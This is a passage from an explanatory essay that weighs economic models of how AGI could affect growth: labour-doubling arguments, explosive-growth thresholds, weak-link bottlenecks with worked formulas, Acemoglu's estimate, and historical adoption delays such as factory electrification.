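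Cunningham's draft *Taking AGI Literally* gives the simplest form of the argument. He says he usually responds to alarm about technology with historical parallels and would be happy if someone talked him out of his conclusion.

### AGI as extra labour

Cunningham starts with 100 million AGIs, each able to do one person's work. This is roughly the number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 that he expects to exist in 2030. The number then doubles every year, which he considers a conservative reading of current trends. He assumes for simplicity that all of them work in the United States, and adds them to the human workforce, as his definition of AGI allows. With a labour share of two thirds, the production equation is:

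Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If labour doubles while capital and technology stay fixed, output rises by 59% (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). Cunningham puts the rise at one third in his draft, which seems to be a mistake and understates his case.

Total labour would at first grow more slowly than the number of AGIs, because people make up most of it at the start. The US labour force is about 165 million, so doubling 100 million AGIs in the first year raises the total from 265 million to 365 million, which is 38% more labour and yields 24% more output. In the fifth year, labour grows by 91% and output by 54%. If the AGIs were spread across the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, the first doubling would add less than 2% to world output, but the sixth would add nearly 30%. Starting with fewer AGIs per worker therefore delays the acceleration by a few years but does not prevent it, as long as the doubling continues.

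Capital would grow too, because higher output pays for more buildings and machines. Cunningham expects output to double every year "pretty soon" once capital catches up. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, a quarter of output goes into new capital, 5% of the old stock wears out each year, and total labour doubles every year from the start. Capital would then take most of a decade to catch up, but output would still grow by about 60% in the first year, 75% in the fifth and 89% in the eighth.

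Faster invention would add to this. Cunningham uses Charles Jones's growth model, in which long-run TFP growth is a fixed fraction of the growth in research labour. If AGI raises the growth of research labour from 5% a year to 100%, TFP growth also rises twentyfold, from about 1% a year to about 20%. Reaching that rate would take about six years, because each doubling of research effort at most doubles the rate of invention.

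Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate the cost of an AGI's hardware from the computing power of the human brain. Their preferred figure for the brain is about 10^15 operations a second, and hardware that could match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, Cunningham's first doubling would cost $1.5 trillion. His fifth, which adds 1.6 billion AGIs, would cost $24 trillion, or most of what the US economy now produces in a year.

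They also work out how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, with no technological progress at all:

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests. At $15,000 per worker, investing 20% is enough, an ordinary rate for a rich country. But matching the brain could take ten times as much computation, which is also within the range of published estimates. The cost would then be $150,000 per worker, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, so chips would take about eight years to become ten times cheaper.

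A larger gap in the estimate is that it leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial robot system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required investment would be 83% of output. Many office jobs need no robot, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. Still, the calculation is much more convincing for cognitive work than for the whole economy.

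Land and energy must eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think output could grow roughly a hundredfold first, because buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land and the sunlight reaching Earth far exceeds human energy use. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than seven years, while one growing 30% a year would take nearly 18.

### If businesses adopt it slowly

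Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, and Cunningham allows for a very slow adjustment in his reply. He compares actual output with potential output, which is what the economy could produce if everyone already used AGI fully. He assumes the gap between them has a half-life of 20 years, so half of it would remain after 20 years if potential output stopped rising. Actual output then closes about 3.4% of the gap each year (1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.034).

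Suppose that both start at 1 and potential output doubles every year. At the end of the first year, potential output is 2 and actual output is:

1 + 0.034 × (2 − 1) ≈ 1.03

Repeating the step gives 1.14, 1.37, 1.87 and 2.89. Output nearly triples in five years, although businesses still use less than a tenth of what AGI makes possible. Growth rises from about 3% in the first year to 55% in the fifth.

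The result depends heavily on how fast potential output grows. The table repeats the calculation with slower growth, and with potential output doubling once and then staying constant. The figures include only the effect of AGI, so ordinary growth would add to them.

| Potential output | Actual output after 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2.9 times | 68 times | 98% |
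| Grows 30% a year | 1.22 times | 2.4 times | 20% |
| Grows 10% a year | 1.06 times | 1.23 times | 4% |
| Doubles once, then stops | 1.16 times | 1.29 times | 2% |

If potential output grows by 30% a year, AGI adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth over the first five years, and most of the change comes in the second half of the decade. If potential output grows by 10% a year, AGI adds only about one point a year at first, which would be hard to notice in the statistics. Slow adoption can therefore hide AGI's effect for a decade if potential output grows quickly by historical standards, but not if it doubles every year.

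The assumption that businesses close a fixed percentage of the gap is also doubtful, because it makes adoption speed up without limit as the gap widens. Poor countries provide a rough test. A country that produces a twentieth as much per person as the leaders could copy their methods, and Cunningham's rule would give it growth of 65% in its first year (0.034 × 19). The fastest catch-up growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, in China, was around 10% a year for long periods and 15% in the best years. Adoption could be faster with AGI, because poor countries lack skilled workers and often good institutions, while AGI could supply the skills and do much of the reorganising itself. But no economy has ever adopted better methods nearly as fast as the first row of the table implies.

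### Output that pays for its own growth

In Cunningham's calculation, the number of AGIs doubles on a fixed schedule. In other models, the number depends on output. More output pays for more chips and more research, research improves technology, and better technology raises output again.

A similar loop may have operated for most of human history. Better farming fed more people, who came up with more ideas. On this theory, growth accelerated over thousands of years, until birth rates fell as countries became richer and extra output no longer led to more people. The data for early periods are unreliable, but the theory also explains why long-run growth stayed low in the twentieth century, when population growth was limited. AGI would restore the link between extra output and new ideas, because the output could be used to buy more chips to run AGI.

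Erdil and Besiroglu express the loop with a short equation:

Y = A × K^β

A is technology, and K is everything that investment can increase, which includes AI workers once AGI exists. β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1% and technology stays the same. Technology improves with spending on research, but ideas get harder to find. If e is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research rises by 1%, growth keeps accelerating when:

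β + e > 1

The best available estimate of e for the US economy is 0.32, so β must exceed 0.68 for the two to sum to more than 1. Today K consists of ordinary capital and β is about one third, so the sum is about 0.65 and the loop fades out. If AI can do all the work, K includes labour as well, and β should be close to 1, because doubling every factory, machine and worker should double output. The sum would then be about 1.32. Doubling K and research would eventually multiply output by about 2.5 (2^1.32), which would allow an even larger expansion in the next round. This is the whole-economy version of the condition for self-sustaining AI research, and it doesn't require AI to improve itself.

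Partial automation has a much weaker effect. The economist Matt Clancy explains why in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, using a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing something requires many different tasks, all of them essential. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of the researchers to help with the rest. But every task also takes 1% more hours each year, because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. If machines took over half the tasks at once, and the researchers retrained, invention would go twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. For it to keep accelerating, machines would have to either take over tasks much faster than before or do all of them.

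The model plausibly explains why a century of automation left growth near 2% and why AGI could break the pattern, but Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether AGI will. Clancy points out that the incentive to automate, the money spent on research and the number of tasks done by machines have all risen since the start of the twentieth century, yet growth has not accelerated. Besiroglu answers that past machines each automated a small part of production, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. Clancy also distrusts the models because economists built them to explain steady growth, and simplifications that are harmless when growth is 2% may make the models inaccurate when it is 20%.

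An economy growing 20% a year would fit about 90 years of normal growth into a decade. Besiroglu estimated a 65% chance of growth at least that fast for ten years once AI can do most work, while Clancy estimated 10% to 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, saw a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. According to Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Davidson has since studied how automated AI research could cause explosive growth, and the conditions for it are demanding.

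### Two simulated futures

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this loop year by year. Investment pays for more computing power and for better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, the resulting AI workers raise output, and part of that output goes back into AI. In the model, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way, and spending on computing exceeds 10% of world output.

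In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised to find that economic growth in their model can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Passing 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Even with these assumptions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

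These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, enough computing power can automate any task, and AI needs no robots to do physical work. A single planner decides all investment for the benefit of households and, in the default version, knows the future perfectly. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also lists omissions that make the model's projections too conservative, most importantly progress in technologies other than AI.

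GATE's near-term results are implausible. In its default version, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, and the economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth forecast extremely unlikely. They cannot fully explain why real investors spend so much less. They suspect that real investment is too low, but acknowledge that investors may see obstacles the model leaves out. GATE is best read as showing that the loop is strong if investors commit a large part of world output to AI. It also adds less independent support than it seems to, because Erdil and Besiroglu worked at Epoch too and made similar assumptions.

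RAND, an American research organisation, compared an economy with AGI to one without it. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, calls them Agent World and Tool World. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI agents can replace both workers and researchers, and labour becomes:

L = H + ω × M

H is the number of people, M is the number of agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10. He ran 1,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain quantities.

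| | Average growth | Median growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, but a few simulations with enormous growth pull that average up. The median gap is 2.6 points. The same simulations also raise the headline estimate that Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.65 times as large. In 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster because agents were scarce and not very good.

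Sytsma's Agent World grows much more slowly than Cunningham's economy, mainly because it starts with fewer agents. Investment in computing ranges from 0.3% to 10% of output, far below the share in GATE, and the number of agents a given amount of computing can run varies by a factor of 1,000. These two quantities explain most of the difference between fast and slow runs. The gains also come late and depend on agents' share of researchers. Growth is barely faster than in Tool World where that share is below a quarter, but more than 25 percentage points faster by 2045 where it is at least 90%.

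Sytsma leaves out transition costs, political resistance and accidents, so he treats his results as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast. He also estimates that for society to prefer Tool World, greater safety or some other benefit outside the model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output, depending on society's aversion to risk. That is a modest amount if autonomous agents carry a real risk of catastrophe.

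### Regulation, intelligence and human service

Cunningham agrees that regulation would hold output below its potential. But a rule that kept output at half its potential would not slow growth, because when potential output doubles, half of it doubles too. To keep growth normal, governments would have to tighten the limits every year, while the rewards for evading them grew. Erdil and Besiroglu note that Britain tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban. Besiroglu adds that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so enforcing a ban would require increasingly wide surveillance.

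The British case is a poor guide to rules that are easier to enforce. A government that bans exports has to police its borders, but one that requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription can refuse to recognise prescriptions without that signature. Clancy points out that law, medicine, accounting, plumbing and many other trades already need licences, and that new drugs and buildings need official approval. Such rules would keep some tasks for people however cheap AGI became. Legislatures might change them if the reward were large enough, but they can take many years to act.

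Other objections concern the value of intelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen observes that IQ is only loosely related to wages, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks people are already close to the limits of intelligence. Cunningham answers that his argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, because it only adds workers of ordinary ability. This is a good answer, but doubling the population also doubles the number of consumers, while AGIs would produce for the people already here, who might not want thirty times as much of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that lifting everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their country would raise output enormously, even without new inventions.

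Cunningham used to make a related objection when he worked at OpenAI. Anyone can already hire cheap workers over the internet, yet online outsourcing is a small part of the economy, so even free online labour might not be worth much. He now attributes the low demand to the quality of that labour, since many well-paid people do their whole job through a computer. But those people usually know their employer's business and have earned its trust, and an AGI would need time to do the same.

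People may also prefer to be taught, treated or entertained by other people, even if a machine does it equally well. Clancy notes that audiences still pay for concerts although they can listen at home to the best performances ever recorded. Cunningham replies that people have spent 200 years replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings. He adds that a taste for human service would affect how much income goes to workers but would not stop the output of everything else from doubling. He is right about the quantity of goods, but if households spent most of their extra income on teachers, nurses and live music, which only people could provide, the economy as a whole would grow much more slowly than factory output.

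## Why bottlenecks could keep growth modest

Cheap AI labour would raise output much less if people still had to do some essential tasks. Economists call such tasks weak links. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines or computers could not have prevented.

Charles Jones, whose growth model Cunningham borrows, thinks weak links will delay most of the gains from AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he accepts that growth may accelerate if machines can do every task a person can, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He points out that computers already invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert. Still, in slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones predicted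 that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### What free cognitive work would add

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, express the idea as a production function in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Without its general productivity term, it is:

Y = (a₁y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

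Each y is the amount of one task that the economy performs, and each a is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. At σ = 0.5 the equation becomes much simpler:

1/Y = a₁/y₁ + a₂/y₂ + …

Bottlenecks could limit growth in the way that stages limit a journey. A traveller who could cover one stage instantly would still have to spend time on the others.

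The same reasoning gives the gain for any σ below 1. When the output of some tasks becomes unlimited, their terms in the first equation fall to zero, because the exponent is negative. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals that task's share of costs. If the free tasks used to account for a share s of costs, the remaining terms add up to 1 − s of the old total, so:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

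The table applies this to software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and to two estimates of the share of cognitive labour. It assumes that the workers and machines doing the other tasks stay as they are.

| σ | Free software (s = 2%) | Free cognitive labour (s = one third) | Free cognitive labour (s = one half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |

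Two of these figures are attributed to Jones. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives about 2% for software, which requires σ = 0.5. The blog Conversable Economist reports 19% for cognitive labour, with cognitive labour making up half of all inputs, which requires σ = 0.2. The two figures therefore can't come from the same value of σ. The 19% may instead come from σ = 0.3, which gives that figure if cognitive labour is half of labour income, or a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume (they print 18%). Half of labour income may have been misreported on the blog as half of all inputs.

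The table also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. An appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper covers the simplest case, in which everyone is equally good at every task that people still do. Output then rises by more, because the remaining tasks get extra workers. If all the freed inputs can move, the gain becomes:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, free cognitive labour worth a third of GDP would raise output by 78%, instead of 19%, if the freed workers moved into the remaining work. That estimate is too generous because it relies on them also adding to the work that machines already do. If they could add only to manual work, doubling the amount done, output would rise by 48%. If they were half as productive as existing manual workers, it would rise by 39%.

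A 19% rise spread over a decade adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. With ordinary growth of 2%, the total stays just inside the American historical range. A 48% rise adds 4 points a year, which takes growth above that range. So even when weak links strongly limit the gains, free cognitive labour could cause a large shock if displaced workers found useful work quickly.

The gains also grow steeply as fewer tasks are left to people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep 5% of tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient at night. If the other 95% became free, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, or about 72-fold if everyone moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well. A limit that high would not keep growth modest for a long time.

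### How low the elasticity is

No one can measure σ for tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. These mostly find elasticities well below 1. The average is 0.3 according to one review, while two recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits on σ, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

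Computers provide separate evidence of bottlenecks. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers has fallen from around 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper. This supports an elasticity of substitution below 1 but doesn't establish whether it is 0.3 or 0.5. The gain from free cognitive work would be 19% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.5.

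### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to ask how much of US growth came from automation. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The switch adds nothing to productivity at first because the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, while people get better at the task very slowly. In US private business since 1950, machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

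They then imagine that machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. By that estimate, TFP would have risen by about 12% over the period instead of about 140%. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, but everything else would have held output back, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

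This calculation requires knowing when machines took over each task, which no statistical agency records. The researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them at different dates. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

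Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their table gives no figure for the lost growth in that case, but the guaranteed loss would be at most 0.04 points of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP. They plan to repeat the queries many times, which will test whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are accurate about factories in 1957.

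The headline result has also changed between versions. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and found that freezing automation would have eliminated 134% of TFP growth, meaning productivity would have fallen. The March version lowers σ to 0.3 and gives 87%, but still gives 134% when σ is 0.5, so the drop comes entirely from the change in σ. Balsinde, summarizing the February talk, reported that automation accounted for "around half" of past growth. Automation plausibly drove much of the growth since 1950, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

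### Two paths from the past

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop like Erdil and Besiroglu's, except that machines take over tasks gradually, in both production and research. They run the model with two sets of numbers, one from private business as a whole and one from the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Every sector behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
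| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth per person in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Result | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | Explosion shortly before 2060, unless people must keep some tasks |

In the explosion, income becomes infinite at a finite date, which means only that growth exceeds what the model can describe. The computing path also starts with 2020 growth at about twice the actual rate, so its dates are illustrative.

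A quantity called Φ determines whether growth eventually explodes. It plays the same part as the sum β + e in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and growth explodes when it exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is current growth in total output. Based on past patterns, x is 1.7 and Φ is about 1. For computing, x is 4 and Φ is about 2. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, past patterns alone would give a Φ of 1.3. The January version used 0.5 for σ, and its main scenario ended in an explosion. In the March version, growth climbs extremely slowly towards 19% a year.

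The model therefore can't show whether past patterns lead to an explosion in the distant future. Its results for this century are much more consistent, putting output in 2060 at 19% above trend in the January version and 13% in the March version. If past patterns continue, it also makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or people keep 3% of them.

Neither path describes AGI within a few years. Even at the computer industry's initial rate, machines would need about 17 years to automate half of the tasks that people still do. Amodei and Hassabis expect AI to match people at all cognitive work long before that. Jones and Tonetti's results are good evidence that AI will have modest effects for decades if it spreads through tasks as earlier machines did, but they don't show that AGI's effects would be modest.

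### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Daron Acemoglu's much-quoted estimate also depends on how many tasks AI takes over. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from research suggesting that AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of the economy. He expected companies to find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. Studies of early AI assistants suggested that it would cut labour costs by about 27% in those tasks, and labour accounted for about 57% of total costs. The calculation is:

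share of tasks: 0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

cost saving in those tasks: 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.154

gain in TFP: 0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years

With the same saving per task, using AI for the whole 20% would raise TFP by about 3%, and using it for half of all work would raise it by nearly 8%. If AI also halved labour costs, the second figure would be about 14%. Multiplying the share by the saving is only reliable for small changes, so the larger figures are rough. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, about ten times his result.

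Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate for the AI tools of 2023. On the measure Todd cites, AI was already assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. This suggests that Acemoglu's assumption of 4.6% over ten years was too low, although the two percentages aren't directly comparable because he weights tasks by their value and counts only profitable uses.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts his 0.71% with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by as much as 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71% is a ten-year total, so the yearly gap is about 250-fold, although one figure is for productivity and the other for GDP. The article is probably right that the gap comes mainly from a disagreement over whether AI's present limits will last or AI will learn to do the complex work where most economic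 value lies.

### Checking as the last human task

Checking may be the last task people hand over to AI. An AI system can draft a contract or design a bridge in minutes, but somebody has to decide whether to rely on the result and answer for any mistakes. If checking takes half as long as the work used to take, a worker's output can at most double, however fast the AI gets, and even if checking takes only a tenth as long, output can rise no more than tenfold.

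The time needed to check results can limit progress, and recent mathematics shows how much that time can vary. Mathematicians may need years to check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, but for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis they mainly have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Few other fields have anything like Lean. A hospital, for example, may not discover that a treatment plan was wrong until the patient gets worse.

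Employers don't check everything, though. A manager who trusts an employee reads only some of their letters. If checking takes a tenth of the original time and people check one piece of work in ten, the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Employers can't yet check so little in work where errors are expensive, because models can complete only short tasks with 99% reliability. A second AI system could check the first, but similar training might lead both to miss the same error.

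Better AI would reduce the checking that people do because they don't trust the machines, but it would not remove checks that the law requires. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people kept even 3% of tasks forever, growth would fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people got better at those tasks. This would happen only in the very long run, after output had risen enormously. Checking would keep growth modest in the first decade only if it took up a large part of the time that AI saved.

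### Disputes about AI and disputes about economics

The clearest disagreement about AI is over how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they expect automation much earlier than Jones does. The post gives 13% growth for 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in their March version.

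Jones has since worked on a model that leaves the pace of AI open. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, considers modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. All three scenarios use the same economic framework, in which displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. Someone can therefore accept Jones's economics and still expect a much larger effect than his work with Tonetti suggests.

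*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises both kinds of objection to the January version. The economic objection is that new ideas improve all tasks at once in Jones and Tonetti's model, but inventors have the most to gain from working on whichever task is holding output back. Weak links should therefore disappear faster than the model predicts. The criticism is fair, although high costs have not made nursing or childcare easy to automate.

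Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. The model already lets capital replace people completely in any automated task, so more digital workers would relieve a bottleneck only if AI could do the task in question. Coey complains that the model has a single stock of ideas and therefore can't represent AI that improves itself faster than other technologies improve. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

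Cunningham objects that AGI by definition leaves no human bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines do everything, so the disagreement is not really about economics. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI in much the same way, and shows that if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people will always have enough work and wages may rise forever. In that case, AGI in this strict sense never arrives, but AI could still take over most of today's jobs.

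The weak-links formula also applies to land and minerals. If natural resources receive 5% of income and everything else becomes unlimited, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, far short of the hundredfold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible. Reaching a hundredfold would take a σ of about 0.6, or much better ways of using land and materials. But even a 3.6-fold rise would mean growth of nearly 14% a year if it happened over a decade.

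## How long adoption takes

Even a large gain from AGI could take years to appear if businesses adopted it slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to an economic effect into four steps: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers create a capability, developers build it into a product, people and firms start using the product, and firms and institutions then reorganise around it. Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. Language models are the capability, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps. Diffusion would mean that everyone tailors software to their own needs.

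People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different steps in its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. OpenAI can release a new product to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to find a use for it.

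### Electric motors in old factories

Factory electrification is the standard example of a long delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but at first, owners who switched to electricity replaced only the engine and kept the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the move to a separate motor on each machine between 1880 and 1930. The motors saved energy, but the larger benefit was more output from the same workers and equipment, partly because owners could arrange machines in the order of production.

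| Step | Electricity in US factories | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | Working dynamos and motors by the 1880s | Models that write code or draft contracts |
| A product uses it | Motors for sale, power from central stations | Chatbots and coding agents |
| Firms adopt it | Half of factory power by about 1920 | About a fifth of US firms, for at least one purpose |
| Firms reorganise around it | A motor on each machine and new layouts, mostly in the 1920s | Rare so far |

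Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he says the switch was slow largely because it was unprofitable to replace old factories that still worked.

Newer research suggests that factories benefited soon after they electrified. *Powering Up Productivity* compares industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants, and finds that electricity raised output per worker quickly and that the gains lasted. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, finds that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not. The national delay may therefore have come mostly from factories that had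 not yet electrified. Many owners may have waited simply because electricity was not yet worth its cost. AI is getting cheaper very fast, so this kind of delay could be much shorter.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that economic effects will take decades no matter how fast AI methods improve.

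"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, which found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Epic's sepsis predictor, a more complex tool, looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to make. This is good evidence about hospitals and courts, but mistakes at an advertising agency are much less dangerous, so safety alone can't explain a delay across the whole economy.

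The essay's next premise is that organisations change slowly even when nothing dangerous is at stake. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by at most 0.9%. The essay's main historical support is the 40-year delay with electricity, but the newer research makes this example less convincing.

The third premise, that AI has to learn from use, is the most important for AGI. A program called AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads. Much of what a company knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from sharing what their AI learns. In her debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have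 a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that people may also be reluctant to be test subjects while developers fix a system's faults.

Cotra suspects that today's AI is unreliable because it lacks certain abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own errors, and that deployment could be rapid once developers supply them. *Lab vs. Life* raises a similar possibility, that a superhuman coder might have general skills that carry over to other work without much feedback. The disagreement is about whether AI will learn a job the way self-driving software learned to drive or the way a new employee learns. A new accountant needs some months to learn how a firm works. A system that met Hassabis's definition of AGI would also learn on the job, and every other copy at the firm could use what one copy learned. The premise therefore describes current AI better than it describes AGI.

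Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hardest obstacles to remove lie outside the AI. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from not modernising is obvious, and a more intelligent computer would not solve the institutional problems behind the delay.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business costs money before it pays. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The dip appears because official statistics miss much of what firms spend on retraining people and redesigning jobs:

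measured output = true output − unmeasured investment

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For three years, eight of them stop making goods to train colleagues, write down procedures and redesign jobs around AI. Sales fall to 92 units a year while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 8%. The firm's true output has not fallen, because those eight people are building a better organisation, but the statistics don't count their work as investment. When the eight return to making goods, the firm produces 115 units a year, and measured productivity rises by 25% from its low point (115 ÷ 92). The statistics then overstate technology's contribution, because they attribute the whole 15% gain over the original level to it, although part of that gain is the return on 24 worker-years of unrecorded investment.

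Productivity figures could stay weak after AGI arrives even if it is useful, because firms may still be redesigning their work around it. A firm that bought AI licences and left every job as it was would also show no gain, but its productivity would not rise later. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out whether firms are redesigning their work.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

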